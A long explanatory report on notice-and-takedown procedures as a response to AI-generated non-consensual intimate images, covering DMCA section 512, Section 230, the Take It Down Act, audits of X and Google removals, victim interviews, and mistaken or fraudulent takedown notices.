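# Notice and takedown as a rapid response to harmful AI outputs

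## What notice and takedown is, and why it is applied to AI

Notice and takedown is a procedure for getting material off the internet without going to court. Someone tells an online host that a particular item is unlawful or harmful, and the host removes it. A host is any service that stores or displays other people's material, such as a social network, a code repository, or a library of AI models. The best-known version dates from 1998, when the United States Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and gave copyright owners a standard way to complain about copies that users post. *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, lists three purposes for this version: to provide a cheap and fairly quick way to settle claims, to set out what online services must do to avoid liability, and to give some protection to users whose material is wrongly removed.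 Variants of the procedure now cover sexual images shared without the subject's consent, and in recent years people have also used it against AI outputs and AI systems themselves.

### One complaint from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, someone copies a photograph of a teacher, Ruth, from her school's website, feeds it to an app that produces fake nudes, and posts the result on a social network. Ruth learns of the picture three days later, when a colleague sends her the link. Notice and takedown starts with a complaint, so the procedure has not begun during those three days.

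Ruth finds the network's reporting form and sends a notice with the address of the post, a statement that the picture shows her and that she never agreed to it, and a way to reach her. A moderator or a program then checks the notice, with little evidence to check it against. The moderator can see that the picture is sexual, but can't tell whether Ruth consented, whether Ruth sent the notice, or, if the fake is good, whether the picture is fake.

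If the notice looks sound, the host deletes the post or blocks it in the countries where it is unlawful. The host then tells the uploader, who can appeal. Under the DMCA, the appeal is called a counter-notice, a formal request to restore the material.

Suppose this uploader does nothing. The post is gone, and the procedure has formally worked. A week later the picture turns up on a second site, because somebody saved it. Ruth's notice went only to the first host, so she has to find the second one's form and start again. Some hosts try to prevent reposts with an image fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from the file that lets a host recognise a copy without storing or sharing the picture. Blocking later copies this way is a form of staydown, whereas an ordinary takedown deals with one post at one address. Fingerprints help only with copies, and the app can turn the same photograph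 into a new picture, with a new fingerprint, within minutes.

Ding and Suresh (2025) object to removal procedures in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, a paper on the software used to make such images. They argue that the victim has to do the work, though she may lack the money or strength for it, while the software keeps producing new images for her to report.

### Who decides

What Ruth can expect depends on why the host responds to her. Many platforms run reporting forms voluntarily. They decide what they will remove, and a user who gets no reply can do little about it. When a court or regulator orders a removal, an official makes the decision and the host has to obey. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a survey of the technology behind AI-made sexual images and the American laws that deal with it, describes a 2024 New York law that lets people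 ask a court to order a website to remove such images permanently. The website has to comply with such an order, but the person has to go to court to get it.

The DMCA popularised a private procedure backed by statute. The host receives the complaint and decides it. The statute gives the host a reason to comply by offering a safe harbour, which is protection from liability that a host keeps if it meets set conditions, such as prompt removal after notice. *Section 512 of Title 17*, the U.S. Copyright Office's guide to the procedure, states that responding to a notice is "always voluntary", but that a host that ignores one gives up its protection if the copyright owner sues.

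The hybrid counts as private governance because a company settles a dispute between two members of the public, and no official reviews the decision unless one of them goes to court. The company also has a stake in the outcome. Services decide partly by their tolerance for risk, according to Communications of the ACM, and since ignoring a valid copyright complaint can bring heavy penalties, the safest course is to remove everything that complainants target. Google invested heavily in human review and still granted 97.5% of the requests it received. Large companies have also written their own rules in addition to the statute. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2025) describes "DMCA-plus" agreements that copyright owners and big platforms negotiated with the safe harbours as the legal background. Under some of these agreements, software filters uploads before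 anyone has complained.

The federal Take It Down Act is closer to a command. People still send their complaints to the platform, but it must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce that deadline.

### Why AI harms ended up here

When Reddit users began posting face-swapped nudes of celebrities in December 2017, no federal statute dealt with AI-made sexual images. In February 2018, under public pressure, Reddit tightened its site rules and banned the main forum, and many of its members moved to another site, MrDeepFakes. The Take It Down Act became law only in May 2025, and its removal duty took effect a year later. State legislatures did more, but they mostly targeted individuals. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly addressed technology companies or services. So for more than eight years, somebody in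 Ruth's position could use the host's own reporting form or, if she could claim a copyright in the picture, send a DMCA notice.

Copyright mattered so much because of Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, which bars courts from treating a host as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provides. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) traces the broad reading of those words to a complaint much like Ruth's. An unknown user of America Online advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number for orders. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received threatening calls and asked the company to act. It took the advertisement down, but a similar one appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that once America Online had notice, it had a duty to remove the posts and screen for new ones. A federal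 appeals court rejected the claim in 1997, reasoning that liability after notice would encourage services to restrict speech. Other courts have largely followed that decision, and several have also refused to order hosts to remove users' posts. California's Supreme Court refused in a case about Yelp reviews, even though the plaintiffs had already won a judgment against the reviewer.

But Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. Before the Take It Down Act, a host could usually ignore Ruth's complaint that a picture defamed or humiliated her without legal risk, but it could face a copyright suit if it ignored her complaint that the picture copied a photograph she owned. Oddly, the person who took a photograph has a stronger legal position than the person in it. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that people who merely appear in a picture most likely cannot use the copyright procedure.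 Courts disagree about whether the exception covers claims over the commercial use of someone's identity. The Congressional Research Service explains that one federal appeals court counts these claims as intellectual property and lets them proceed, while another allows only federal intellectual property claims.

States cannot easily fill the gap, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. California required social networks to remove election-related deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge John Mendez held that the requirement violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

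This protection has recently weakened. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of a suit by boys who said that X had refused to remove sexual videos of them. The court held that Section 230 did not bar their claims of negligence and of defective design in X's reporting system, according to *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025). A year later the same court ruled that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability but not blanket immunity from suit, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF predicts that hosts will now take down more speech in response to spurious legal threats. If that is right, ordinary complaints will begin to put some of the same pressure on hosts that copyright notices have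 since 1998.

It is also doubtful that Section 230 applies when the host's own AI makes the picture, because the statute covers information provided by someone else. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that the statute's application to AI-generated content is unclear and in some cases unlikely. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned their photographs into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the case may test the limits of Section 230.

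### The image, the tool and the weights

Ruth complained about an image, but she could have complained about the tool that produced it or the model weights that the tool runs on. The image is an output, one thing that an AI system produced. The tool is the app, or the model offered on a website, that the uploader used. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without help from the company that trained it.

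If a host removes the output, the tool can make another. If an app store drops the tool, its users lose an easy way to make such pictures, but anyone with the weights can build a new app around them. Removing the weights from a host stops new downloads there, but copies already on people's computers still work. An adapter is a small file that changes what an existing model produces, for example so that it depicts a particular person. It serves the same purpose as a tool, but people can copy and share it like weights.

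Tracing an image back to the model that generated it is hard in practice. Ding and colleagues point out that "nudifying" apps advertise their use of generative AI without naming the underlying model, so a complainant who has found the app still may not know whose model it runs on. Sometimes the complainant can turn to a more visible company. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifying websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62.

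The legal argument also depends on the target, because a ban on a tool affects everything people might do with it, whereas a demand to remove an output concerns one picture. A 2026 Minnesota law forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify images, and xAI sued to stop it three days before it was due to take effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law immediately, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. Techdirt, a technology-policy site critical of such apps, still considered the law badly drafted, partly because it also covers edits that the person pictured has agreed to.

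### Four tests

Whatever the target, one can judge a removal procedure by its speed, its accuracy, its resistance to abuse and its reach.

A takedown procedure is fast enough if it removes the material before most of the people who would have seen or copied it can do so. Speed is usually measured as time to takedown, which runs from the report to the removal. Most large platforms reported medians below 24 hours for 2024 under EU law. This measure leaves out the time before the report, which was three days for Ruth's picture. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the whole interval from posting to removal in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, using more than 500,000 removals of illegal content that five platforms had logged in an EU database. The expected delay ranged from about 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube, where most cases concerned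 copyright. For non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, it was 6 days.

The same researchers then simulated how posts spread among some 10,000 accounts, using real follower data from Twitter. When removal took less than nine hours on average, illegal content and people's exposure to it fell by roughly 95% or more. When removal took a day on average, exposure fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, including the generous one that a removed post vanishes from every feed at once and nobody has a saved copy to post again. For model weights, even nine hours may be too slow, since one person who downloads the file can pass it on to everybody else.

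An accurate procedure removes everything the law or the host's rules forbid and nothing else. A procedure can fail by leaving Ruth's picture online or by over-removal, which means taking down material that was lawful and within the rules. A host that grants nearly every request will help Ruth but harm anyone who faces a mistaken complaint. Such complaints are not rare. In a sample of about 1,800 copyright requests to Google Search from 2013, 4.2% targeted the wrong content and another 28.9% had features that put the claim in doubt, according to Communications of the ACM. Short deadlines make mistakes more likely. Truong and colleagues note that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline because platforms would have had to judge what was unlawful without time to wait for a court.

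Some wrong notices are lies. A politician might report a genuine photograph as a fake, or a company might claim to own a model that a rival trained. A procedure resists abuse if lying leaves the liar worse off, and if the other side can get its material back while it still matters. American copyright law makes people who knowingly misrepresent a claim liable for the resulting damages and legal fees. Uploaders can lie too, and a false counter-notice could put a picture like Ruth's back online.

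Reach is the test of whether a procedure works beyond the host that received the notice, including on other hosts, in other countries and on private computers. To pass, the procedure has to make Ruth's picture hard to find wherever people who know her might look, or a dangerous model hard to get from anywhere. The U.S. Copyright Office advises that a foreign host may respond to an American notice if it worries about liability; otherwise the complainant has to try the law of the country where the site's owners or servers are. A site that exists to publish forbidden material is unlikely to worry much about liability. MrDeepFakes, the site to which many of Reddit's face-swappers had moved, had more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 because a company that supplied it with an essential service had cut it off.

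## Copyright notices against AI-made nude images

Congress designed the copyright procedure for works such as songs, films and novels, and victims of sexual images have had to use it instead. It worked within about a day on one large platform, but it is far from clear that it works at all on the small sites where much of this material ends up.

### The procedure in section 512

To keep its safe harbour under section 512 of the copyright statute, a host first has to name an agent to receive notices, show the agent's contact details on its site and register them in a public directory, all before any complaint arrives. Ruth, the teacher in the hypothetical case, could look up the social network's agent in the directory or use the network's own copyright form.

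Her notice has to be in writing. The text of the statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, lists six things that it must contain:

- the signature of the copyright owner or of someone acting for the owner
- the copyrighted work, which here would be the original photograph
- the material to remove, with enough information to find it (usually its web address)
- contact details for the person complaining
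- a statement that this person believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

Ruth doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright to send this notice. If it identifies the work and the material and includes a way to reach her, the host has to contact her or otherwise help her supply anything else that's missing. If any of those three is missing, the host can ignore the notice and keep its protection.

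After receiving a valid notice, the host must "expeditiously" remove the material or block access to it. The statute sets no deadline in hours or days. The U.S. Copyright Office says the acceptable time depends on the type and size of the service, and that large services generally must act faster than small ones. The host has no duty to search for other copies.

The host must then take reasonable steps to tell the uploader promptly about the removal. If the host does this and handles any reply correctly, it is not liable to the uploader for removing the picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

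An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the material by mistake or misidentified it. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host passes it to Ruth and must restore the picture between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless Ruth first reports that she has filed a lawsuit. Under section 512(f), either side owes damages if it knowingly makes a false statement.

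This stage gives victims some protection, because an anonymous abuser must identify himself to file a counter-notice. If he does, the picture goes back up unless Ruth files a federal lawsuit within about two weeks. In that time she must find the money to sue and, if the work is American, register the copyright first.

Hosts must also adopt, and reasonably apply, a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. The statute doesn't set how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer. According to the Copyright Office, the term can include users who have repeatedly had material removed after notices, even if no court has found that they infringed anything. A copyright notice can therefore put the uploader's account at risk as well as getting the picture removed.

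A similar rule applies to search engines. The complainant identifies a link instead of a stored file, and the search engine removes the link from its results. Victims use this rule when a site ignores them.

### Where copyright fits badly

Copyright complaints appeal to victims partly because the host doesn't have to judge whether the victim consented. The sender asserts ownership, and the host mostly checks that the notice is complete.

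The main weakness of copyright notices is that the photographer usually owns the copyright. A victim can send a notice about a selfie, but if a former partner filmed her, he probably owns the copyright in the recording. Ruth would need whoever owns the rights to her school photograph to send a notice or authorise her to send one.

In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) think it unlikely that a person shown in an AI-made nude image will own the copyright in it. She might still argue that the fake copies a photograph she took, though they list how closely it resembles the original as an open question. That argument looks strongest when an app has altered a selfie and kept the face, pose and background, and weakest when a model has learned her likeness from many pictures and produced a new scene. The researchers nevertheless found a few complaints about deepfakes in an archive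 of copyright notices, and they attribute these complaints to people trying any available route.

The procedure can also expose the victim's personal details to her abuser. The statute requires the host only to tell the uploader that it has removed the material, but some hosts forward the whole notice, including the sender's name and address. A lawyer or removal company can sign in the victim's place, but many victims can't afford one.

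### The audit of X

These objections would matter less if hosts removed the pictures anyway. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing how X, formerly Twitter, responds to copyright notices and to complaints under its own ban on non-consensual nudity. CSCW, a computing conference, later accepted the study for October 2026.

The researchers used AI to generate nude images of five invented women, then ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none of the images resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They then used five other accounts, in the invented women's names, to report every post. They reported the 25 posts from five of the posting accounts for copyright infringement and the 25 posts from the other five for nudity.

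The researchers kept the two messages as similar as they could. One began "I own the copyright to this photo" and the other "This is a photo of me". Both then refused consent and asked for immediate removal. The copyright message also contained extra legal wording, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group. Removal took 20.3 hours on average, with the fastest taking about 13 hours and the slowest less than 25 hours. X removed none of the pictures in the nudity group during the three-week study and did not respond to the reports.

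X also treated the uploaders differently. It temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed them the full text of the notices. If the women had been real, this would have given the uploader a real person's name, email address and street address. The five accounts in the nudity group heard nothing, although X's written policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts such an image.

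Chance can't plausibly explain why X removed 25 pictures reported through the copyright form and none reported through the nudity form. But the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions, because X removed all the reported pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other. Also, only the nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman does not have. The missing identification could therefore explain part of the gap, though X never wrote back to ask for it.

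The audit covered only X, in 2024, before the federal duty to remove such images within 48 hours took effect. All five invented women were young and white. The accounts were new and had few followers, and the average post drew about eight views in three weeks. This kept the fake nudes from spreading, but it also means the audit can't show how X treats an image that is already popular.

The copyright claims were doubtful because an AI model had made the pictures. X seems to have accepted the notices based on their form, without establishing who owned the images or whether anyone did. That helps dishonest complainants as much as victims with a weak claim to ownership. The removals were also narrow. In trial runs, removing a reported post left an identical picture online, even when the same account had posted both.

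*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports Li's conclusion from an interview with the University of Michigan: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit is good evidence that X treated the two routes differently, but weaker evidence about why. X allows consensual nudity, so its moderators face a harder judgment in a nudity complaint than in a copyright one, regardless of any threat of a lawsuit. Still, copyright notices led to removal in about a day even though the copyright rule sets no deadline, and the obvious explanation is that ignoring a notice could be expensive.

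That threat has since weakened. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, in which music companies tried to hold an internet provider liable for its customers' piracy. The Court held that a company contributes to its users' infringement only if it intends to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). To show intent, a copyright owner must prove that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. An analysis in the National Law Review concludes that the safe harbour now matters less, and that the ruling's logic extends to web hosting. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer, disputes that hosts can simply ignore notices, pointing out in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* that the Court paid attention to how Cox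 had enforced its rules. Either way, the audit records what X did when the legal risk was greater.

### The Lumen archive

The same research group found much worse results in *A Law of One's Own*, which studied notices that real complainants had sent. The notices came from Lumen, a Harvard archive of removal requests that companies such as Google choose to share. Li and colleagues searched it for terms like "revenge porn" and "sextortion" and used a language model to discard irrelevant requests. They followed 1,564 requests covering 70,502 web addresses. Every day for four weeks in August and September 2024, their software checked whether each page still loaded and whether Google still listed it. Some requests were already about four weeks old when the checks began, so the researchers could estimate how long pages survive over 61 days.

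Hosts removed only 4% of the pages within 48 hours of the request and about 47% within 61 days. The researchers recorded 5,535 removals, but the 47% is less certain than the 4% because it is a statistical estimate that allows for pages they could watch for only part of the period. Google delisted about 10% of the addresses within 48 hours and nearly all of them by the end. Its median delisting time was 11.7 days according to the paper's abstract but 11.37 according to its results.

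Most of these requests did not come from people in Ruth's position. In 1,514 of them, performers or their representatives complained about copies of commercial work, such as videos from the subscription site OnlyFans. Only 50 concerned private images. Google handled those faster, delisting 58% of the addresses by the third day and 87% within a week. The hosts removed the private images unevenly, with 95% of the pages still up on day five, 64% on day six and 39% on day 50. With so few requests, a single site clearing a long list could have caused the drop between days five and six.

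The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that X obeys copyright notices while other hosts ignore them. In the audit, X stored the pictures and received the notices. The Lumen requests went to Google, which only links to the pages, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone had also written to the sites. Some complainants turn to Google only after a site has refused them, which would skew the sample toward uncooperative hosts. The 4% is therefore the share of pages that disappear within two days of a complaint to Google, not how often hosts comply within two days of receiving a notice.

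Even so, the kind of host probably explains much of the gap. X is a large American company with a lot to lose in a copyright suit. The researchers looked separately at the 13 sites that appeared most often in complaints about private images over two years. Twelve ranked outside the 2,500 most visited adult sites in the country, although each of the 13 drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visitors a month. Ten offered a way to request a copyright removal, though that doesn't guarantee anybody read the requests. Small sites also have little public reputation to protect.

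Each report in the audit covered a single post and used wording the researchers had refined in advance, whereas a request in Lumen could list as many as 1,000 web addresses.

If somebody in Ruth's position has a plausible copyright claim, a notice to a large American platform is worth sending. When the pictures are on a site that makes its money from them, a notice to Google may be more useful than one to the site. Once Google delists a page, people who search for her name are less likely to find it, though anyone who has the link can still open it.

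### What reporting demands of victims

A test that uses invented women can't show how tiring the reporting process is for real people. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 13 people in the United States, including men, who had tried to report intimate images of themselves. The study, which appeared in 2026 at CHI, another computing conference, covers intimate images generally and not only AI-made ones. The researchers sought people with long experience of reporting, some of them through an advocacy group, and left out people who had never started a report. The interviews therefore show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

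Participants were able to stop reporting after anywhere from several hours to two or three years, and two were still reporting. Some people had chosen to avoid finding out about new copies, so stopping did not always mean the pictures were gone.

One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by the time the company acted, people had downloaded it and posted it elsewhere. She was especially angry that hosts leave a picture visible while they review a complaint about it. Another participant filled in Google's form four to six times, roughly every two or three days, because the sites kept putting the pictures back. Each time, the participant had to find the images, take screenshots and send them to Google. A third reported an impostor's Instagram account every day and asked ten or fifteen friends to report it too. Instagram then disabled the account for three days.

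Each site also had its own form and categories, so participants had to guess which category would get a response. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes these reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

Companies responded more readily to lawyers, whom most participants couldn't afford. Even with a lawyer, one woman needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who was sending intimate pictures of her to people she knew. Copyright owners have an advantage here because Section 512(h) lets them ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify an uploader. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and the host must comply whether or not it has removed the picture.

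Some participants held back from reporting more because they feared the abuser would retaliate or file a complaint in return. Li and colleagues list disclosing the reporter's identity under the DMCA as one way a company can make a case worse.

One participant who had used the DMCA procedure wanted to keep its structure but drop the question of ownership. The victim would instead formally declare that she appears in the picture and did not agree to its publication, and the uploader could respond. This would remove the absurd question of who took the picture, and it would cover AI-made images without any argument about who owns them. It would not protect the victim's privacy unless the host also kept her details from the uploader. It would also require the host to consider consent, which copyright lets it avoid.

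### What a day's delay costs

An illustrative calculation shows why a delay of hours mattered so much to participants. Suppose the rate at which a picture gets new views halves every 12 hours from when it first appears. Removing it after *t* hours then prevents a share 2^(−*t*/12) of the views it would eventually have received. The table gives the results, with a second column for a picture whose rate of new views halves every 48 hours.

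| Time from posting to removal | Views prevented if the rate halves every 12 hours | Views prevented if the rate halves every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 96% |
| 25 hours | 24% | 70% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 50% |
| 2 weeks | almost none | 1% |

The 12-hour figure is an assumption that nobody has measured for sexual images. Earlier research cited in Li and colleagues' audit found that online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after about 17 hours, so a fast decline is plausible. But a picture that turns up in searches for somebody's name may attract a few viewers at a time for years, so removing it late would help more than the first column indicates. The calculation also overstates the benefit of removal because it ignores copies.

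The simulation by Truong and colleagues gave a more favorable figure for a day's delay, about 60%, but it used an average delay instead of a fixed one, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The hours in the table run from posting, but X's 25 hours ran from the report. Ruth did not hear about her picture until three days after it was posted. If the rate of views halves every 12 hours, even an instant response at that point would prevent less than 2% of them. In the slower case, it would prevent about 35%.

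Hosts could save some of the remaining time by hiding a reported picture while they review it, as the woman with the Tumblr picture wanted. Li and colleagues suggest much the same in the Lumen study. If a report arrives three hours after posting and the review takes another 45 hours, hiding the picture at once prevents 84% of the views on the faster assumption, compared with 6% if the host waits until the review is finished. But anyone willing to send a false report could also get a lawful picture hidden immediately, at least until somebody checked it.

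## Mistaken and dishonest takedown notices

A host that removes pictures as soon as somebody complains will sometimes remove lawful ones. Many hosts accept this because wrongly removing something usually harms them far less than wrongly leaving it up.

### Why hosts remove lawful material

Suppose a host receives a complaint and puts the chance that the material is unlawful at *p*. If the host leaves unlawful material up, it can expect to lose *L* in penalties or damages. If it removes lawful material, it loses *C*, perhaps because an annoyed user posts less. On average, leaving the material up costs *p* × *L* and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Removal is therefore cheaper whenever

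*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

Suppose *C* is $5 and *L* is $53,088, the maximum penalty the Federal Trade Commission can seek per violation of the Take It Down Act. If the penalty is certain, the threshold is about 0.009%, so the host should remove the material even if only one such complaint in 10,000 is justified. If the host expects to pay the penalty in only one case in 100, *L* falls to about $531 and the threshold rises to about 0.9%.

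Suppose a politician reports an embarrassing photograph as a fake, and the moderator is 95% sure that it is genuine and lawful. The host's expected cost is $26.54 if it leaves the photograph up and $4.75 if it deletes it. Investigating doesn't pay either, since a perfect investigation would save the host at most $4.75.

The $5 is an assumption, and a real host has more to consider. It has to pay staff to handle complaints and appeals. Deleting too freely hurts its reputation and may drive users away, but leaving fake nudes online can also make people leave. Losing a popular uploader costs more than losing an obscure one, so a host has more reason to check a complaint about a large channel. *p* is also fixed in the model, although a host known for removing everything will probably attract more false complaints.

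For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of copyright notices and found much the same reasoning. One host described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Damages for copyright infringement can reach $150,000 per work, whereas the sender of a false notice is liable only for provable losses. Hosts also routinely use their terms of service to limit their liability to users. Some still paid people to examine doubtful notices. Most of their lawyers said they felt obliged to fight abuse of the system, and several pointed out that users who stopped trusting a site would go elsewhere.

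### How many notices are wrong

Urban and colleagues also produced the error rates for Google Search that Communications of the ACM cites. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from the 108 million removal requests that companies, almost entirely Google, shared with the Lumen archive between May and October 2013. Law students then compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted.

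In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Across the whole archive, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million requests, though given the sampling error, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 7 million.

The researchers also found that 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity, slightly below the 28.9% reported in Communications of the ACM. These requests were not necessarily wrong. About half of them, 15.4% of the sample, may not have met the statute's requirements, such as identifying the work properly. Another 7.3% of the sample involved possible fair use, the right to use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism.

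A reply on a University of Akron blog calls the study "narrow and misleading" and says it overstates its findings. The study is narrow, since 99.8% of the requests concerned Google's web search. Google also helped to fund it, though the researchers say no funder saw the results before publication. But some of the researchers' choices would have made the error rate too low. In 26% of cases the material was gone, so the students could not examine it, and the researchers generally assumed those requests were valid.

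Nearly all the web search requests came from automated systems. Urban and colleagues also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses. They found serious questions about 70.2% of these requests. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the share was still 36.8%. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that human senders were "even worse on average" than machines, but that automation had made it difficult or impossible for people to review the notices.

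More recent figures from YouTube also show more problems with notices from the general public. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that in 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests made through its public copyright form to be probably false claims of ownership. YouTube's breakdown for the second half of 2023 compares this form with two tools available to fewer people.

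| Removal tool | Probable false ownership claims | Other invalid requests | Removals that led to a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

These are YouTube's own judgments, so a removal based on a false claim that fooled its reviewers would count as valid. Still, the gap suggests that restricting access keeps out many dishonest senders. Restricting access doesn't help much with sexual images, because someone like Ruth is usually sending her first notice and needs a form that anyone can use.

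YouTube's largest copyright system, Content ID, compares uploads with reference files from approved copyright owners without waiting for notices. The owners usually take the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video. In 2025 the system produced 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. These figures don't show what share of all claims were mistaken, because people with a good case are more likely to object, an uploader also wins if the claimant fails to answer within 30 days, and undisputed claims aren't necessarily correct.

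A single error in an automated system can also lead to many mistaken claims. A news channel once gave Content ID a file containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's. Ordinary notices can cause large-scale mistakes too. For example, a complaint about leaked code led to the mistaken removal of about 8,100 repositories.

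### Why so few people object

The DMCA relies on uploaders to correct mistakes by sending counter-notices, but they rarely do. Of the hosts and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues questioned, only one reported receiving more than a handful a year. Many had received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare acted on 54,357 copyright reports about material it hosted and received four counter-notices or appeals, according to its *Transparency Report*.

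People object more often on YouTube, where counter-notices followed 9.9% of removals requested through the public form in 2025. One likely reason is that users can lose their channel after three copyright strikes. A host in the Urban study noticed that users tended to ignore their first two notices and fight the third, which would have closed their accounts.

Some people don't object because they know they are in the wrong. Others don't understand copyright law, or are frightened by a notice from a large company's lawyers. Someone whose web page disappears from search results may not know about the complaint, because the statute does not require search engines to pass it on.

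The requirement to give a name and address can also be dangerous. One host told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive men who tried to get their former wives' current addresses by filing copyright complaints against pictures the women had posted. A woman in that position can protect her address only by leaving her picture offline.

Even a successful counter-notice may come too late. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after copyright complaints. The statutory wait of at least 10 business days before they could be restored covered a good part of the time left in the campaign.

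YouTube rejected 75.8% of the counter-notices it received in the second half of 2023, instead of forwarding them to the complainant, because they lacked required details or gave no valid reason. One uploader's explanation was "I gave credit to the copyright owner", which is not the same as having permission. A host that restored everything on request would therefore also restore a lot of infringing material.

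### Fake claims against journalists and shops

Some false notices are deliberate. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes one sent against the British think tank after it criticised a public relations firm. The sender copied the think tank's article onto a fake website, then complained to Google that the original was the copy. If the fake page carries an earlier date, a reviewer who compares only the dates will side with the wrong party. YouTube calls people who do this "backdaters".

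Google removed an investigation of Clickout Media by Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, from its search results after a bogus notice. Google had restored it by March 31, 2026, but Techdirt points out that the article was probably missing when public interest was highest. A false notice can therefore succeed even if the host later reverses its decision, as long as the article is missing while interest is high. By the end of June, a second Press Gazette story about the company had disappeared in the same way, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

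*‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, gives a rare account from someone who sells this service. Monitori, a Georgian outlet and OCCRP member, lost its whole YouTube channel over copyright complaints against three videos, one of which showed luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife. YouTube's notification included a complainant's email address, so a Monitori reporter wrote to it, posing as a customer.

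The man who answered said he worked from India and charged between $3,000 and $5,000. He confirmed he had taken down Monitori's channel, but said he didn't know who had ordered the job because the client had come through another seller. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel. Facebook had also removed Monitori's page over a false claim, days after YouTube took down the channel, and restored it after Monitori objected.

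Businesses have used the same trick against competitors. In November 2023 Google sued two residents of Vietnam, alleging that they and others had used 65 accounts to send copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. They claimed to represent Amazon in one notice about a T-shirt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023). Google blamed the notices for the removal of "over 100,000 businesses' websites" in its statement *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, but one shop can have many web addresses, so the number of businesses may have been much smaller.

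In September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Google by default in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), so Google's evidence was never tested at trial. Google is also one of the richest companies in the world, whereas a T-shirt shop that lost its listings could hardly pursue unknown people abroad through a federal court.

### Notices that AI writes

Copyright owners have used software to find copies and send notices for well over a decade. Google Search received reports of more than five billion web addresses in 2025, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Most of these reports came from automated systems that don't need generative AI because they fill in the same form repeatedly.

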